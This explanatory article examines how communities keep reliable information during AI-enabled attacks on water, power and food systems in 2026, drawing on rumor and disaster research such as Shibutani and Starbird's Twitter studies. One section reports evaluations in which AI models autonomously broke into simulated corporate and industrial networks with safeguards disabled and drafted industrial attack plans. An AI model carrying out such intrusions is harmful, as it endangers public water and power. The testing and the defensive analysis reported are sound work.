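# How communities keep reliable information during AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure

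## What does an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure look like to the people affected?

Community information resilience is a community's ability to get, check and share information that people can act on while normal channels are failing or untrustworthy. The topic draws on disaster sociology, which since the 1950s has studied how people in floods, storms and explosions find out what is happening and decide what to do. It also draws on computer security, because water plants, power stations and phone networks now run on computers that intruders can sometimes reach. In July and August 2026, hackers attacked water systems in at least a dozen US states, and in October a cyberattack disrupted the refrigerators at some 700 French supermarkets. AI models became much better at hacking that year, and security agencies in the US and Britain began to report that attackers were using them.

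An attack is AI-enabled if AI helped find weaknesses, write the attack code or run the intrusion. This includes both a hacker who has a chatbot draft a script and a program that breaks into a network on its own. AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model made or altered, whether true or false. Examples include a city's boil-water notice that a chatbot translated into Somali and a fake video of a burning substation.

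A rumor is a claim that people pass on before anyone has verified it, and it may turn out to be true. Misinformation is false information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. A stranger who makes up a story that the water is poisoned spreads disinformation, and a neighbor who believes the story and repeats it spreads misinformation. An official warning is a message from a responsible authority that states a danger and what to do about it. A notice that hackers have entered the city's network is a warning only if it also tells residents what to do.

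An offline channel, like a battery radio or a poster on the library door, passes information without the internet or the mobile network. A local institution is a body that residents deal with directly, such as a council, fire service, water utility, clinic, school, place of worship or local newsroom. The water utility can be both the target of the attack and the body that residents expect to explain it.

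### Information as one part of community resilience

Resilience began as a physical term for a material's ability to bend under a load and spring back. *Community Resilience as a Metaphor, Theory, Set of Capacities, and Strategy* (Norris, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) reviews how psychologists, ecologists, geographers and disaster managers borrowed the word, and proposes a definition for disasters. It defines community resilience as a process that links a set of networked capacities to a community's return to functioning after a disturbance. Norris and colleagues expect temporary dysfunction after any severe or surprising event, and keep the word "resistance" for the rare case where resources block the shock completely. A resilient town can therefore function poorly for several weeks, and it doesn't have to return to how it was, since adapting to a changed situation also counts.

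They sort the capacities into four sets. Economic development covers jobs, housing, health services and how fairly people share them. Social capital is the ties and mutual trust that let people get help and information from one another. Information and communication includes the systems that inform the public, the sources people trust, and the community's shared account of what happened to it. Community competence is the ability to solve problems and make decisions together.

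In Norris and colleagues' model, a capacity helps in a crisis if it is robust (it keeps its strength under stress), redundant (something else can stand in for it) or rapid (people can get at it quickly). For example, a radio station with its own generator is robust, and a town that can fall back from text alerts to a loudspeaker van has redundancy. Norris and colleagues speculated that any one of these attributes might be enough, but said that only evidence could settle it. They cite the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, which destroyed New York's emergency operations center. The staff had no spare center, but made up for it by getting other resources quickly.

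Norris and colleagues draw on the communications scholar Patricia Longstaff, who argued in 2005 that information improves survival only if it is correct and reaches people intact. Few people have time to check information in an emergency, so much depends on whether they already trust the sender. They are more likely to rely on a close, local source than on a distant one. Longstaff ranked a trusted source above every other resilience asset a person or group can have. That ranking is a judgment from a review of the literature, not a measurement, and Norris and colleagues also quote an earlier conclusion that the link between providing information and preparedness "remains tenuous".

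According to the paper, networks often depend on a few very well-connected members, or hubs, which make a system efficient but fragile, because the whole can fail if an attacker or accident takes out a hub. A town that routes every announcement through one website has this weakness. The paper's theory covers only events with a sudden start and a definite end, and excludes war and chronic hazards. It fits the 2026 attacks only loosely, because they came in waves and, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, during a war with Iran.

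### Two separate uses of AI

AI can help break a service, and it can produce content about the failure, but either can happen without the other. Hackers might use AI-written code to cut off a town's water while the town's rumors are all made up without AI. A worn-out transformer might fail without any attack, and someone might still post an AI-made picture of an explosion. When both happen, the person who makes the content need not know the attacker or have planned anything in advance.

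Evidence that attackers used AI in an intrusion is in logs and recovered code, which investigators hold and release slowly, if at all. Residents cannot see whether AI was used, because a pump stops the same way whether a chatbot or a person wrote the script that stopped it. Residents deciding whether to drink the water do encounter AI-generated content on their phones, though they may not recognize it and often cannot tell who made it.

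### The US water attacks, July and August 2026

Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and alarms. On April 7 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The agency first described one manufacturer's devices and on July 22 added those of other manufacturers, including Siemens, according to Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, a Reuters report.

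Four days later, on Sunday, July 26, and Monday, July 27, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. On Monday, local media reported that four cities had issued notices about cyberattacks on their networks. Residents could not have known from those notices that the attacks were part of a single event, or how large it was. Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency, gave a fuller account on Tuesday, July 28. It called the event a "coordinated cyberattack" and said it knew of no city asking residents to change how they used their drinking water. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the agency could not yet discuss who was responsible or give specifics.

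ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) shows how little other information was available that afternoon. The state disclosed no further details of the attacks, but its chief information security officer said his staff were helping utilities "restore operations safely". An attentive reader could infer that something had stopped working, though not what or where. Under the definitions above, none of this was an official warning. Officials told people about a danger and reassured them that they didn't have to do anything. That reassurance appears to have been sound, since state authorities later said they had found no sign of contaminated water.

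By Friday, July 31, attackers had reached water systems in several states. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities had issued notices telling residents to boil their water and had switched to manual operation. Utilities commonly issue boil-water notices when pressure drops, because contaminated water can enter a pipe that has lost pressure. In manual operation, staff take their systems offline and run the plant by hand, and the water may keep flowing throughout.

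Over the following weekend, the number of affected states rose from at least seven to at least 12, according to KPRC AM 950's *Water Systems In Five More States Hit By Cyberattacks* (2026), published on Tuesday, August 4. The story repeated public statements from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that intruders had changed passwords and administrator settings, and that in some places pressure had fallen or alarms had stopped working. Michigan officials said that all their systems had continued to operate safely. The publisher, iHeartRadio, tagged the story "ai-assisted", which probably makes it AI-generated content in the sense used here. Such content includes ordinary news summaries, and this story's main figures agree with other reporting.

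Within ten days, the same wave of attacks had left people in Minnesota with instructions to carry on as normal and people in some other places with instructions to boil their water. People could learn from national coverage that water systems were under attack, but to find out which instruction applied to their own tap water, they needed their utility or someone in touch with it.

Neither of the July 28 reports mentions AI. Three weeks later, on August 19, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and EPA wrote in a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. They looked for poorly protected devices exposed to the internet and relied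 on publicly known weaknesses. Water was one of six sectors the agencies listed as most targeted. The agencies assessed that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools.

The agencies also judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They named no actor and did not mention the July attacks on water systems, so the link between the activity and those attacks is circumstantial. Siemens was on CISA's July list of targeted manufacturers, and Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, described the controller as a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, read the advisory as a sign that the campaign now reached beyond water. This evidence makes it plausible, perhaps likely,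 that AI helped in some of the summer's intrusions, but it does not establish that AI helped in any particular one, let alone all of them. A town that issued a boil-water notice after a cyberattack in July therefore cannot tell from the advisory whether the attackers used AI.

### The refrigerators, October and November 2026

The attack in France had more visible effects. During the night of Sunday, October 11, attackers got into the refrigeration systems of supermarkets across the country and changed the defrosting settings so that the equipment warmed up. On Monday customers found empty cabinets, and staff in one Paris store filled boxes with spoiled food. At least 15 fires broke out. ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) gives these details from a report by France's cybersecurity agency. The chief prosecutor of Paris, Laure Beccuau,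 put the number of affected supermarkets at 700.

Beccuau gave that figure on November 9, four weeks after the event, and announced international arrest warrants for three Iranians the same day. The French agency blamed two units of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which it said had worked through front groups posing as vigilante hackers. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and biased". A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, including French blood banks, whose staff had to move some blood to other cold storage.

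If the French account is right, the front groups added disinformation to the attack, since anyone who took their names at face value would have blamed independent activists. This doesn't require AI, and none of the findings ABC News relayed concerns AI. They describe altered temperature settings, a list of retail chains and an alleged chain of command. The refrigeration attacks belong here because they show how sabotage of everyday equipment reaches the public, though they are not evidence that AI was involved.

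### What AI models can do to infrastructure now

The best public measurement of how well AI models can attack networks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range so far in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed it. Designers often plant a way into such networks, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a corporate network with no planted route and a design that had gone through security review.

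Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the released product would not get the same help. The lack of a security team is less of a caveat for a small water utility than for a bank, because many operators of essential services are short of staff and money, and some may have nobody watching either.

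There is less evidence that AI can attack a water plant than that it can attack an office network. The institute also has a simulated industrial control system, and Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through it, in 3 of 10 tries. Yellow is a secondary source, and the result predates the newest models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that the security company Frenos had tested the planning stage alone. Its researchers gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to assemble complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%, and the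 best US model with freely downloadable weights in only 5.2%. Producing a plan doesn't show that a model could carry it out, and Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, so it gains from alarm. The spread between models still suggests that what an attacker can do depends heavily on which model the attacker can get.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that attackers were getting their AI from cheap open models or illegal resellers of access, which makes the safeguards on official products less reassuring. Earlier in November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that long-tolerated flaws are now easy to find and exploit in bulk, according to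 *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). For critical infrastructure, the main forecast in NCSC's *Cyber chief* is of AI-powered attacks on Britain within two years. After the December test, the agency told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

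Residents will probably see more frequent attacks on more places at once. A water outage will look the same whether or not AI helped cause it. But if attacks used to be limited by a shortage of people who understood pump controllers, and AI now lets those people work faster or lets people with less training do the work, then small utilities that were not worth attacking become worth it. Dozens of them could then have to explain themselves to the public in the same week, while the state and federal officials they would normally ask for help are busy with the others. Minnesota had a version of this problem in July, whether or not AI was involved.

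### Why these events are hard to read

The Minnesota attacks left residents almost nothing to see, unlike a flood or an earthquake, which leaves damage that people can see and roughly interpret. A July 30 news photograph from Plymouth, one of the affected cities, shows a water tower standing as usual. Residents had to trust officials that there was a crisis, and the same officials were telling them not to worry about it.

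Any symptoms looked like those of an ordinary fault. Low water pressure usually means a burst main or a failed pump. A supermarket manager who finds thawed food will think first of a power cut or a broken compressor, and a fire in one shop suggests bad wiring. People at a single site can't see the pattern, which is visible only to someone who can see many sites at once. Conversely, once people have heard that hackers are attacking water systems, a routine burst main can look like sabotage.

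The operators may be nearly as uncertain as their customers. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the scenario to plan for is a plant losing both control and sight of its equipment, so that a physical process runs in a state that "nobody in the control room can see". The intruders who disabled alarms at some US utilities had done part of this. Even an honest utility in that condition cannot answer questions about the water confidently until someone has gone out to check by hand.

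The cause then takes days or weeks to come out, because investigators need to examine equipment and may not want to show an attacker what they know. The delay was longer in Britain. The Telegraph reported on August 22 that hackers backed by Iran had forced a power plant to shut down for four days around the time the US water attacks began. When Sabin wrote about it three days later, the type of plant was still not public. The shutdown did not affect the wider power supply, so few people would have had reason to ask about it.

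When people do get an explanation, somebody disputes it. Officials and security experts pointed to Iran as the likely source of the US water attacks, while the FBI and EPA named no suspect. President Donald Trump dismissed the Iranian explanation and blamed Minnesota's state leadership. Governor Tim Walz responded by citing federal cuts in cybersecurity staff and the threat from Iran. Minnesotans who wanted to know what had happened to their local water system were in effect choosing between two politicians, and many would have chosen before hearing any evidence. Iran's foreign ministry denied the French charges and mocked the French government as "unable even to control refrigerator temperatures".

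Under a boil-water notice, residents do the same thing whether a hacker or a rusted valve caused the pressure to drop, and a utility that waits to be certain of the cause before issuing one is making a mistake. The cause does affect what people should expect next, because an attacker can come back or move on to another town, whereas a repaired main usually stays repaired. It also affects whether people can be sure that a message comes from the source it names. Intruders who have changed the passwords on a pump controller may also have got into the utility's email and social media accounts, and in the first days residents have no way of telling.

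## Why do rumors spread when services fail?

When the taps run dry and the utility can't yet explain why, residents ask each other, and some of the answers are guesses. Psychologists and sociologists have studied such guesses since at least the 1930s. Some treat a rumor as a report that people distort as they pass it on, which suggests that a town should concentrate on correcting errors. Others treat it as an answer that people work out together because nobody in authority has given them one, which suggests that the town should give people better answers sooner.

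### The Bihar earthquake, 1934

On the afternoon of January 15, 1934, an earthquake struck northern India and Nepal. It killed an estimated 7,000 to 20,000 people in India, where the province of Bihar suffered worst, and about 8,500 in Nepal. It also cut communications. People in Calcutta heard about the earthquake the same day but took two days to learn how much of northern Bihar it had destroyed.

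Jamuna Prasad, an Indian psychologist who had trained at Cambridge, recorded what people were telling each other after the earthquake. Marcussen describes Prasad's method in *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, the introduction to a history of the earthquake's aftermath. Prasad interviewed people, wrote down what he observed and listed accounts from newspapers. In Patna, the provincial capital, he could check rumors himself. He seems to have got the rumors from Darbhanga, a much harder-hit district, from newspapers or other people. He kept collecting until the end of February, by which time the roads had reopened and people knew the extent of the damage, and he followed up after aftershocks in June and August.

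Many of the rumors were predictions, for example that January 23 would be a fatal day, that Patna would cease to exist on February 26, and that a severe earthquake would arrive with the lunar eclipse. In his encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, written in the mid-1960s, the American sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani summarized Prasad's explanation that people who cannot account for a change feel a distracting sense of incompleteness and try to fill in what is missing. This helps explain the predictions. A common explanation for the earthquake was an unlucky grouping of planets, and anyone who accepted it could look at the sky and conclude that more disasters were coming.

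Prasad thought that rumors belonged to the group, and that researchers could not explain them by studying individuals alone. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman took no account of his work in their 1947 theory, and he answered them in a second article in 1950.

Leon Festinger, another American psychologist, then made Prasad's rumors famous by using them, as Prasad had not intended, to support his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). The theory holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict. Festinger argued that the Bihar rumors came from an area that had felt the shock but escaped damage. People there were frightened but saw no reason to be, so they passed on predictions of disaster that justified their fear. But Marcussen points out that Patna district recorded almost 150 deaths, and that many houses and large old buildings in the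 city lay in ruins. Prasad's rumors are therefore not evidence for Festinger's explanation, because the people who spread them had seen real destruction. His explanation may still be right for a cyberattack like the one in Minnesota, which worried the public but left the water towers standing and no visible damage.

### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman studied rumor during the Second World War, when the US government feared that rumors would damage morale and security. Their best-known result is a formula, R ~ i × a. R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is, and the tilde means "varies with".

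Suppose a town loses its water, and we score each factor from 0 to 10 for illustration. Water matters a great deal, so importance is 8. Nobody knows what has happened, so ambiguity is 9, and the product is 72. Then the utility issues a clear statement that cuts ambiguity to 3. People still need water, so importance stays at 8, but the product falls to 24. Officials can do little to make a water outage less important, so the formula implies that they should focus on reducing ambiguity. Because the factors multiply, it also implies that rumor disappears if either one is zero, so people don't pass on rumors about things that don't matter to them or that they already know for certain.

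The formula can't be used as a measurement because researchers have found importance hard to define and have no agreed scale for it. It is also unclear whether the "amount" of rumor means the number of different stories, the number of people who have heard one, or the number of times people repeat it. Shibutani wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship. Allport and Postman adapted the formula from Douglas McGregor's earlier work on how people make predictions and did not derive it from data on rumors. The choice to multiply the two factors matters a good deal. If they were added, the utility's statement would reduce the total from 17 to 11, a fall of about a third, compared with two thirds under multiplication.

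Some evidence suggests that a rumor's importance affects how far it spreads. In a 1948 study, Festinger and colleagues traced a rumor in a housing project. It claimed that a community worker who wanted to start a nursery school was a communist. The rumor had reached 62% of residents with children aged one to five, compared with 28% of other residents. This difference fits the formula, but people may simply have told the story to the neighbors it concerned.

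In 1953 the psychologist A. Chorus added the audience's critical ability to the formula. In his version, people who are better at judging claims pass on fewer rumors. Ralph Rosnow, an American psychologist, rebuilt the theory around anxiety. He argued that people spread rumors to cope with worry as well as uncertainty, and that very anxious people pay less attention to whether a story makes sense. In *Viral Buzz*, an essay on Covid-19 rumors, the sociologist Fine (2021) separates plausibility, whether a claim fits what people already believe about the world, from credibility, whether they trust the person telling them.

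Adding trust changes the worked example most, because the utility's statement cuts ambiguity to 3 only for people who believe it. If half the town believes it, that half drops to 24 while the other half stays at 72, for an average of 48. A clear statement from a distrusted utility might then do less good than a vaguer one from a trusted source.

Personal connections also matter, though the formula doesn't include them. In *The Spacetime Continuum*, a sociology dissertation, Fitzhugh (2015) counted tweets containing the word "tornado" by county after a severe tornado hit Moore, Oklahoma. Counties whose residents had more personal ties to Moore's county produced more of these tweets. Fitzhugh treats all informal talk about a disaster on Twitter as rumor, a broader definition than most, so the result is better evidence of where people talk about a disaster than of where they pass on unverified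 claims.

### Rumor as improvised news

Shibutani argues in *Improvised News* (1966) that people need news when something has disrupted their routine and they have a decision to make. Normally they get it from newspapers, broadcasters and officials. If they want more than those sources supply, or don't trust what they get, they turn to each other. They pool what they have seen, interpret it based on what they already assume, and settle on the account that seems most plausible. Once the question is answered, it is no longer urgent, and people treat the account as history rather than news.

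A rumor in this sense is a joint attempt to solve a problem, and the result can be right or wrong. In the week after the atomic bomb, survivors in Hiroshima discussed several theories of what had destroyed their city (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007, *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*). One was that the Allies had sprayed a fine mist of gasoline. Another, which was correct, was that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles. In an example from Shibutani, the group reached a false conclusion. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They interpreted these tactics using what they knew of the French irregulars of 1870, and came to believe that priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers held machine guns.

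On this account, anything that delays the news encourages rumor, whether a fallen phone line or a censor. Shibutani added that people who know the news is censored want unofficial news even more. Official news is also normally scarce in a disaster, and Fitzhugh cites studies going back to the 1940s that found official sources usually fail to keep ahead of what people tell each other.

How carefully people judge reports depends on how excited they are. Shibutani compared many cases and concluded that mildly excited people stay in their usual networks, judge reports critically, and end up reasonably close to the truth. Intensely excited people talk to strangers, accept reports that match the prevailing mood, and act on claims they would otherwise question. Bored people pass on stories for fun without believing them. In August 1955, a week after severe floods, a rumor that a dam was about to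 break caused people to flee Port Jervis, New York. Most residents turned first to friends and relatives, but some warned anyone they could reach.

In *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a history of rumor research, Donovan (2007) finds that much of the research is based on the assumption that rumors fill a vacuum created by ambiguity. Researchers began to challenge this assumption in the late 1960s. It is still a good first guess about why rumors spread in a town without power, but it doesn't explain why some keep spreading when there is plenty of news, as one of the Boston rumors below did.

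### Six rumors from Boston and Sydney

Social media let researchers watch rumors form minute by minute, which Prasad and Shibutani could not do. In *Could This Be True?* (2016), Starbird, Spiro and colleagues studied three rumors from the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 and three from the December 2014 siege of a Sydney café, where a gunman held 18 people for 16 hours. They searched about 10.6 million tweets on the bombing and 5.4 million on the siege for keywords linked to each rumor. Three trained coders then read each distinct tweet they found and marked whether it affirmed or denied the rumor and whether it expressed uncertainty.

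| Rumor | Outcome | Tweets | Affirming | Denying | Voicing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man about to propose at the Boston finish line had lost his girlfriend to the bombs | False | 3,146 | 79% | 16% | 2% |
| US agents staged the Boston bombing | False | 3,568 | 92% | 4% | 43% |
| A missing student was one of the Boston bombers | False | 27,934 | 82% | 16% | 12% |
| A Sydney hostage had phoned the radio host Ray Hadley | True | 2,679 | 97% | 1% | 23% |
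| Police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim part of Sydney | False | 1,338 | 38% | 61% | 11% |
| The Sydney gunman was wearing a bomb | False | 2,583 | 71% | 3% | 23% |

Starbird and colleagues found two main ways of voicing doubt, and many tweets used both. One is a "shield", which protects the writer if the claim turns out to be false. The writer may attribute the claim to someone else ("police said", "reports state", "apparently") or mark it as unsettled ("possibly", "unconfirmed"). The other is to think aloud by proposing theories, challenging them or asking questions. The paper calls this milling, a word disaster researchers also use for the checking people do before they act on a warning. About a third of the uncertain tweets were leading questions, such as one asking, with a link, whether a named person was one of the bombers. Such a question can spread an accusation as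 effectively as a statement, without committing the person who asks it to the claim.

For most of the rumors, doubt came earlier than denial. The clearest example is the missing-student rumor, which began at 7:38 p.m. on April 18, a few hours after the FBI released photographs of its suspects, when people on Twitter and Reddit thought they saw a resemblance to the student. It grew slowly for the next seven hours. Of its first 780 tweets, 529 expressed uncertainty and 18 denied it. At 2:50 a.m. someone tweeted, without hedging, that the student had been named on the Boston police scanner. Twelve minutes later the rumor had reached 653 tweets a minute. From then on, only 13% of tweets about it expressed doubt.

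The student had nothing to do with the bombing. The people who speculated during the evening mostly said that they were speculating, which is close to Shibutani's picture of a group reasoning toward an answer. Most of those who repeated the claim after 2:50 a.m. believed they were passing on a police report, which was the kind of news they had been waiting for.

The rumor that US agents had staged the bombing fits the vacuum idea less well. It produced eight tweets in its first 24 hours and began spreading rapidly on April 17, after the website InfoWars published an article about it. It resurged repeatedly, often when another article appeared, and was still spreading when the data collection ended on April 21. By then news about the bombing was plentiful, and people tweeting about the rumor had become more certain. Only about 14% of the tweets in the last 24 hours expressed doubt. People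 seem to have been using this rumor to support their existing view of the government.

### How often do crisis rumors prove true?

One of the six rumors was true, but this sample can't show how often crisis rumors are true. Starbird and colleagues picked the six to study how people talk, and researchers tend to notice a rumor after it has become notorious. The proportion also depends on whether one counts stories or tweets. The true rumor accounted for only about 6% of the tweets, because two thirds of them were about the accusation against the student. To estimate a real rate, someone would have to list every unverified claim as it appeared, before anyone knew which were true, and then follow each one to an answer. Some claims never get an answer. Shibutani pointed out that people never test many of the reports they hear, and that these become part of what everyone knows.

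The evidence on whether rumors become more or less accurate as they travel is better, but it conflicts. Allport and Postman showed a picture to one person, who described it to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. The accounts became shorter, kept a few striking details, and drifted toward what the tellers already expected. Other researchers repeated the experiment and got much the same result, but some studies outside the laboratory did not. Theodore Caplow, a sociologist who studied rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, found that many rumors became more accurate as they spread. In 1955 Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick ran a study in a girls' school where the principal had just removed four students from class. They planted a rumor that the four were connected to some missing exam papers, and found no distortion.

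The difference is probably that the soldiers had reason to check a rumor and some way to do it. Someone in the laboratory chain hears a stranger's description once, has no stake in it, and can't go back and ask. Caplow's soldiers were in danger, so they tried to check what they heard, and they dropped details that officers denied. Their rumors moved along a few regular routes, and men who proved unreliable lost their place in them. So a group filters errors when its members care about the answer, can check it, and know who has been right before.

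An outage that follows an attack can leave people unable to check what they hear. A resident can see whether the lights are on down the street, but not whether someone has tampered with the chlorine in the water. The sources a group can check may also share its mistakes. Fine notes that close friends tend to know the same people and trust each other, which lets information flow smoothly but discourages anyone from checking outside the circle. Officials can spread rumors too. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported rapes and killings in New Orleans as fact because the mayor and police chief had said so. DiFonzo and Bordia list these among the rumors that later proved baseless.

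### What corrections can do

Shibutani called official denials "usually ineffective" because a rumor grows only if people find it plausible, and a denial doesn't make it less plausible. He thought threats of prosecution and other attempts at suppression also failed. Yet the soldiers Caplow studied did listen to denials, which leaves open when a denial works.

An official correction seemed to stop a false rumor about police raids in Sydney on December 15, 2014. The rumor appeared on Twitter at 11:29 a.m., in tweets that credited Ray Hadley's radio show, and peaked between 11:45 and 12:05. At 12:50 p.m., 81 minutes after the first tweet, the Australian Federal Police tweeted that the reports were incorrect. Users retweeted the correction 475 times, and only 39 of the roughly 500 tweets affirming the rumor came after it. Starbird and colleagues conclude that the police tweet effectively ended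 the spread.

Their own timeline makes the effect look smaller, because the rumor had already gone quiet before the police spoke. At 11:55 a.m., in the middle of the peak, another user had tweeted that there were no raids and that police were at the Lakemba mosque as part of an induction day. This was correct, and it explained why people had seen officers in the area, which the police denial did not. In Prasad's terms, the user filled the gap, while the police only said that the rumor had filled it wrongly. The user's tweet might have contributed to the decline credited to the police tweet, although a single case can't show it.

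The Boston rumors suggest how little time officials can have to respond. A press office that saw the accusation against the student in the evening would have had hours to respond, while there were fewer than 800 tweets about it and most of the writers were still unsure. An office that first noticed it at 2:50 a.m. and took an hour to clear a statement would have responded about 48 minutes after the peak. Many denials of the marriage proposal story came only after CNN published an article refuting it, when most of the people who would share the story had already done so. Starbird and colleagues suggest that software could look for expressions of doubt, which appear before denials and would give officials more time.

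These cases don't establish a deadline for correcting false rumors. Finding one would require comparing many false rumors that officials corrected early, late or never. Even then, the results could be skewed, because officials would probably have chosen to correct the worst ones.

Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, who led the Twitter research, argue in Issues in Science and Technology's *Rumors Have Rules* (2023) that officials should not respond to every false rumor, because a correction can draw attention to a story that was about to die out. They advise them to estimate how far a rumor is likely to spread and how much harm it could do, and to act early on those that score high. Their checklist for estimating spread includes uncertainty, importance, trust in official information, novelty, emotional force and whether people can join in. They designed the checklist for election officials and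 think it would work in other crises, but the essay reports no test of this. They also prefer the word "rumor" to "misinformation" because it lets officials respond before anyone knows whether a claim is true, without risking their credibility by wrongly calling it false.

The largest organized effort to correct rumors dates from the Second World War. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips*, a "rumor clinic" in Boston printed rumors and debunked each one with a fact from a local expert. Volunteer "rumor wardens" listened for new ones in places like hair salons and cafés. In less than a year, more than 50 other clinics opened across the United States. The growth in clinics isn't evidence that they reduced rumors, and Shibutani judged that appeals to the public to fight rumors usually did little more than make people more aware that others might deceive them.

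Shibutani thought the only method that worked was to convince people that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine, so that they would blame it for any inconvenient story. In a water emergency, people who have learned to do this may also dismiss a neighbor's true report that the water smells of chemicals.

### Why an attack of unknown cause is a strong case

An attack on water, power or food storage is important in Allport and Postman's sense, because it affects nearly everyone and they have to decide what to do within hours. It is also highly ambiguous, since at first even the operator may not know what failed or why. A burst main might score 8 for importance and 3 for ambiguity, because everyone understands burst mains and can see a crew digging up the road. If people were talking about hackers, the same outage might score 8 and 9, which makes the product of the two scores three times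 as large.

A utility can reduce ambiguity about one question without reducing it about another. Suppose the question of whether the water is safe scores 9 for importance, and a clear instruction lowers its ambiguity to 2, for a product of 18. The question of who carried out the attack might score only 6 for importance, but if nobody knows, its ambiguity stays at 9 and the product is 54. Rumors would then be mostly about the culprit. A town might reasonably accept that, since a wrong guess about who did it won't make anyone drink bad water.

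Rumors can still hurt people. A deliberate attack, unlike a storm, has a culprit, and people who don't know who it is may blame the wrong person or group. After the Boston Marathon bombing, the crowd blamed an innocent student. Fine notes that speculation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, made some Americans hostile toward Muslims. After the 1923 Kanto earthquake in Japan, rumors that Korean residents were committing crimes led mobs to murder them. In the summer of 2026, when US officials were pointing to Iran, Iranian Americans would have been the people most exposed to such rumors.

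A utility also can't hurry investigators, who are slow to name a culprit and may withhold some of what they know. They may have good reason to, but if Shibutani is right, people who know that officials are withholding information will look harder for it elsewhere.

A public alert about hackers can create ambiguity, because it gives people a new explanation for things they would otherwise have ignored. In spring 1954, drivers in Bellingham, Washington, noticed pits in their windshields. They suspected vandals at first, then sand fleas or cosmic rays, and finally fallout from the hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding pits too. The pits were real, but drivers hadn't noticed them until they had a reason to look. The scare faded when scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories, which Spiro and Starbird attribute to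 the trust people had in those authorities at the time.

After the July attacks, residents with cloudy water or weak pressure were in the same position as those drivers. A utility can't dismiss their calls as rumor, because during an attack one of those calls may be the first sign that a pump has failed.

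## How do people respond to warnings, and do they panic?

When a utility finds intruders in its pump controls, officials have to decide how much to tell customers, and they often hold back because they expect panic. Disaster researchers have looked for panic since the 1950s and found very little of it. They have found that people usually check a warning before acting on it, and sometimes spend too long checking.

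### The evidence on panic

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) distinguishes two meanings of "panic": extreme and groundless fear, and flight in which people drop even the strongest social rules, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Fear is common in disasters, and survivors often say "panic" when they mean they were frightened. The claim that panic is rare refers to the second meaning.

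E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, told the sociologist Lee Clarke that its nearly 700 field studies contained only a few marginal cases of anything he would call panic. Clarke's *Panic* (2002) also cites the US survey of the bombing of Germany and Japan, which found little chaos except for some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

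Panic seems a poor explanation for two disasters that the public blamed on it. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Guests in its main room lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and fire came in, some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but they didn't attack the people in front of them. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. In 1979 a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati killed 11. People near those who had fallen formed a cordon to protect them, while people further back kept pushing because they didn't know anyone had fallen.

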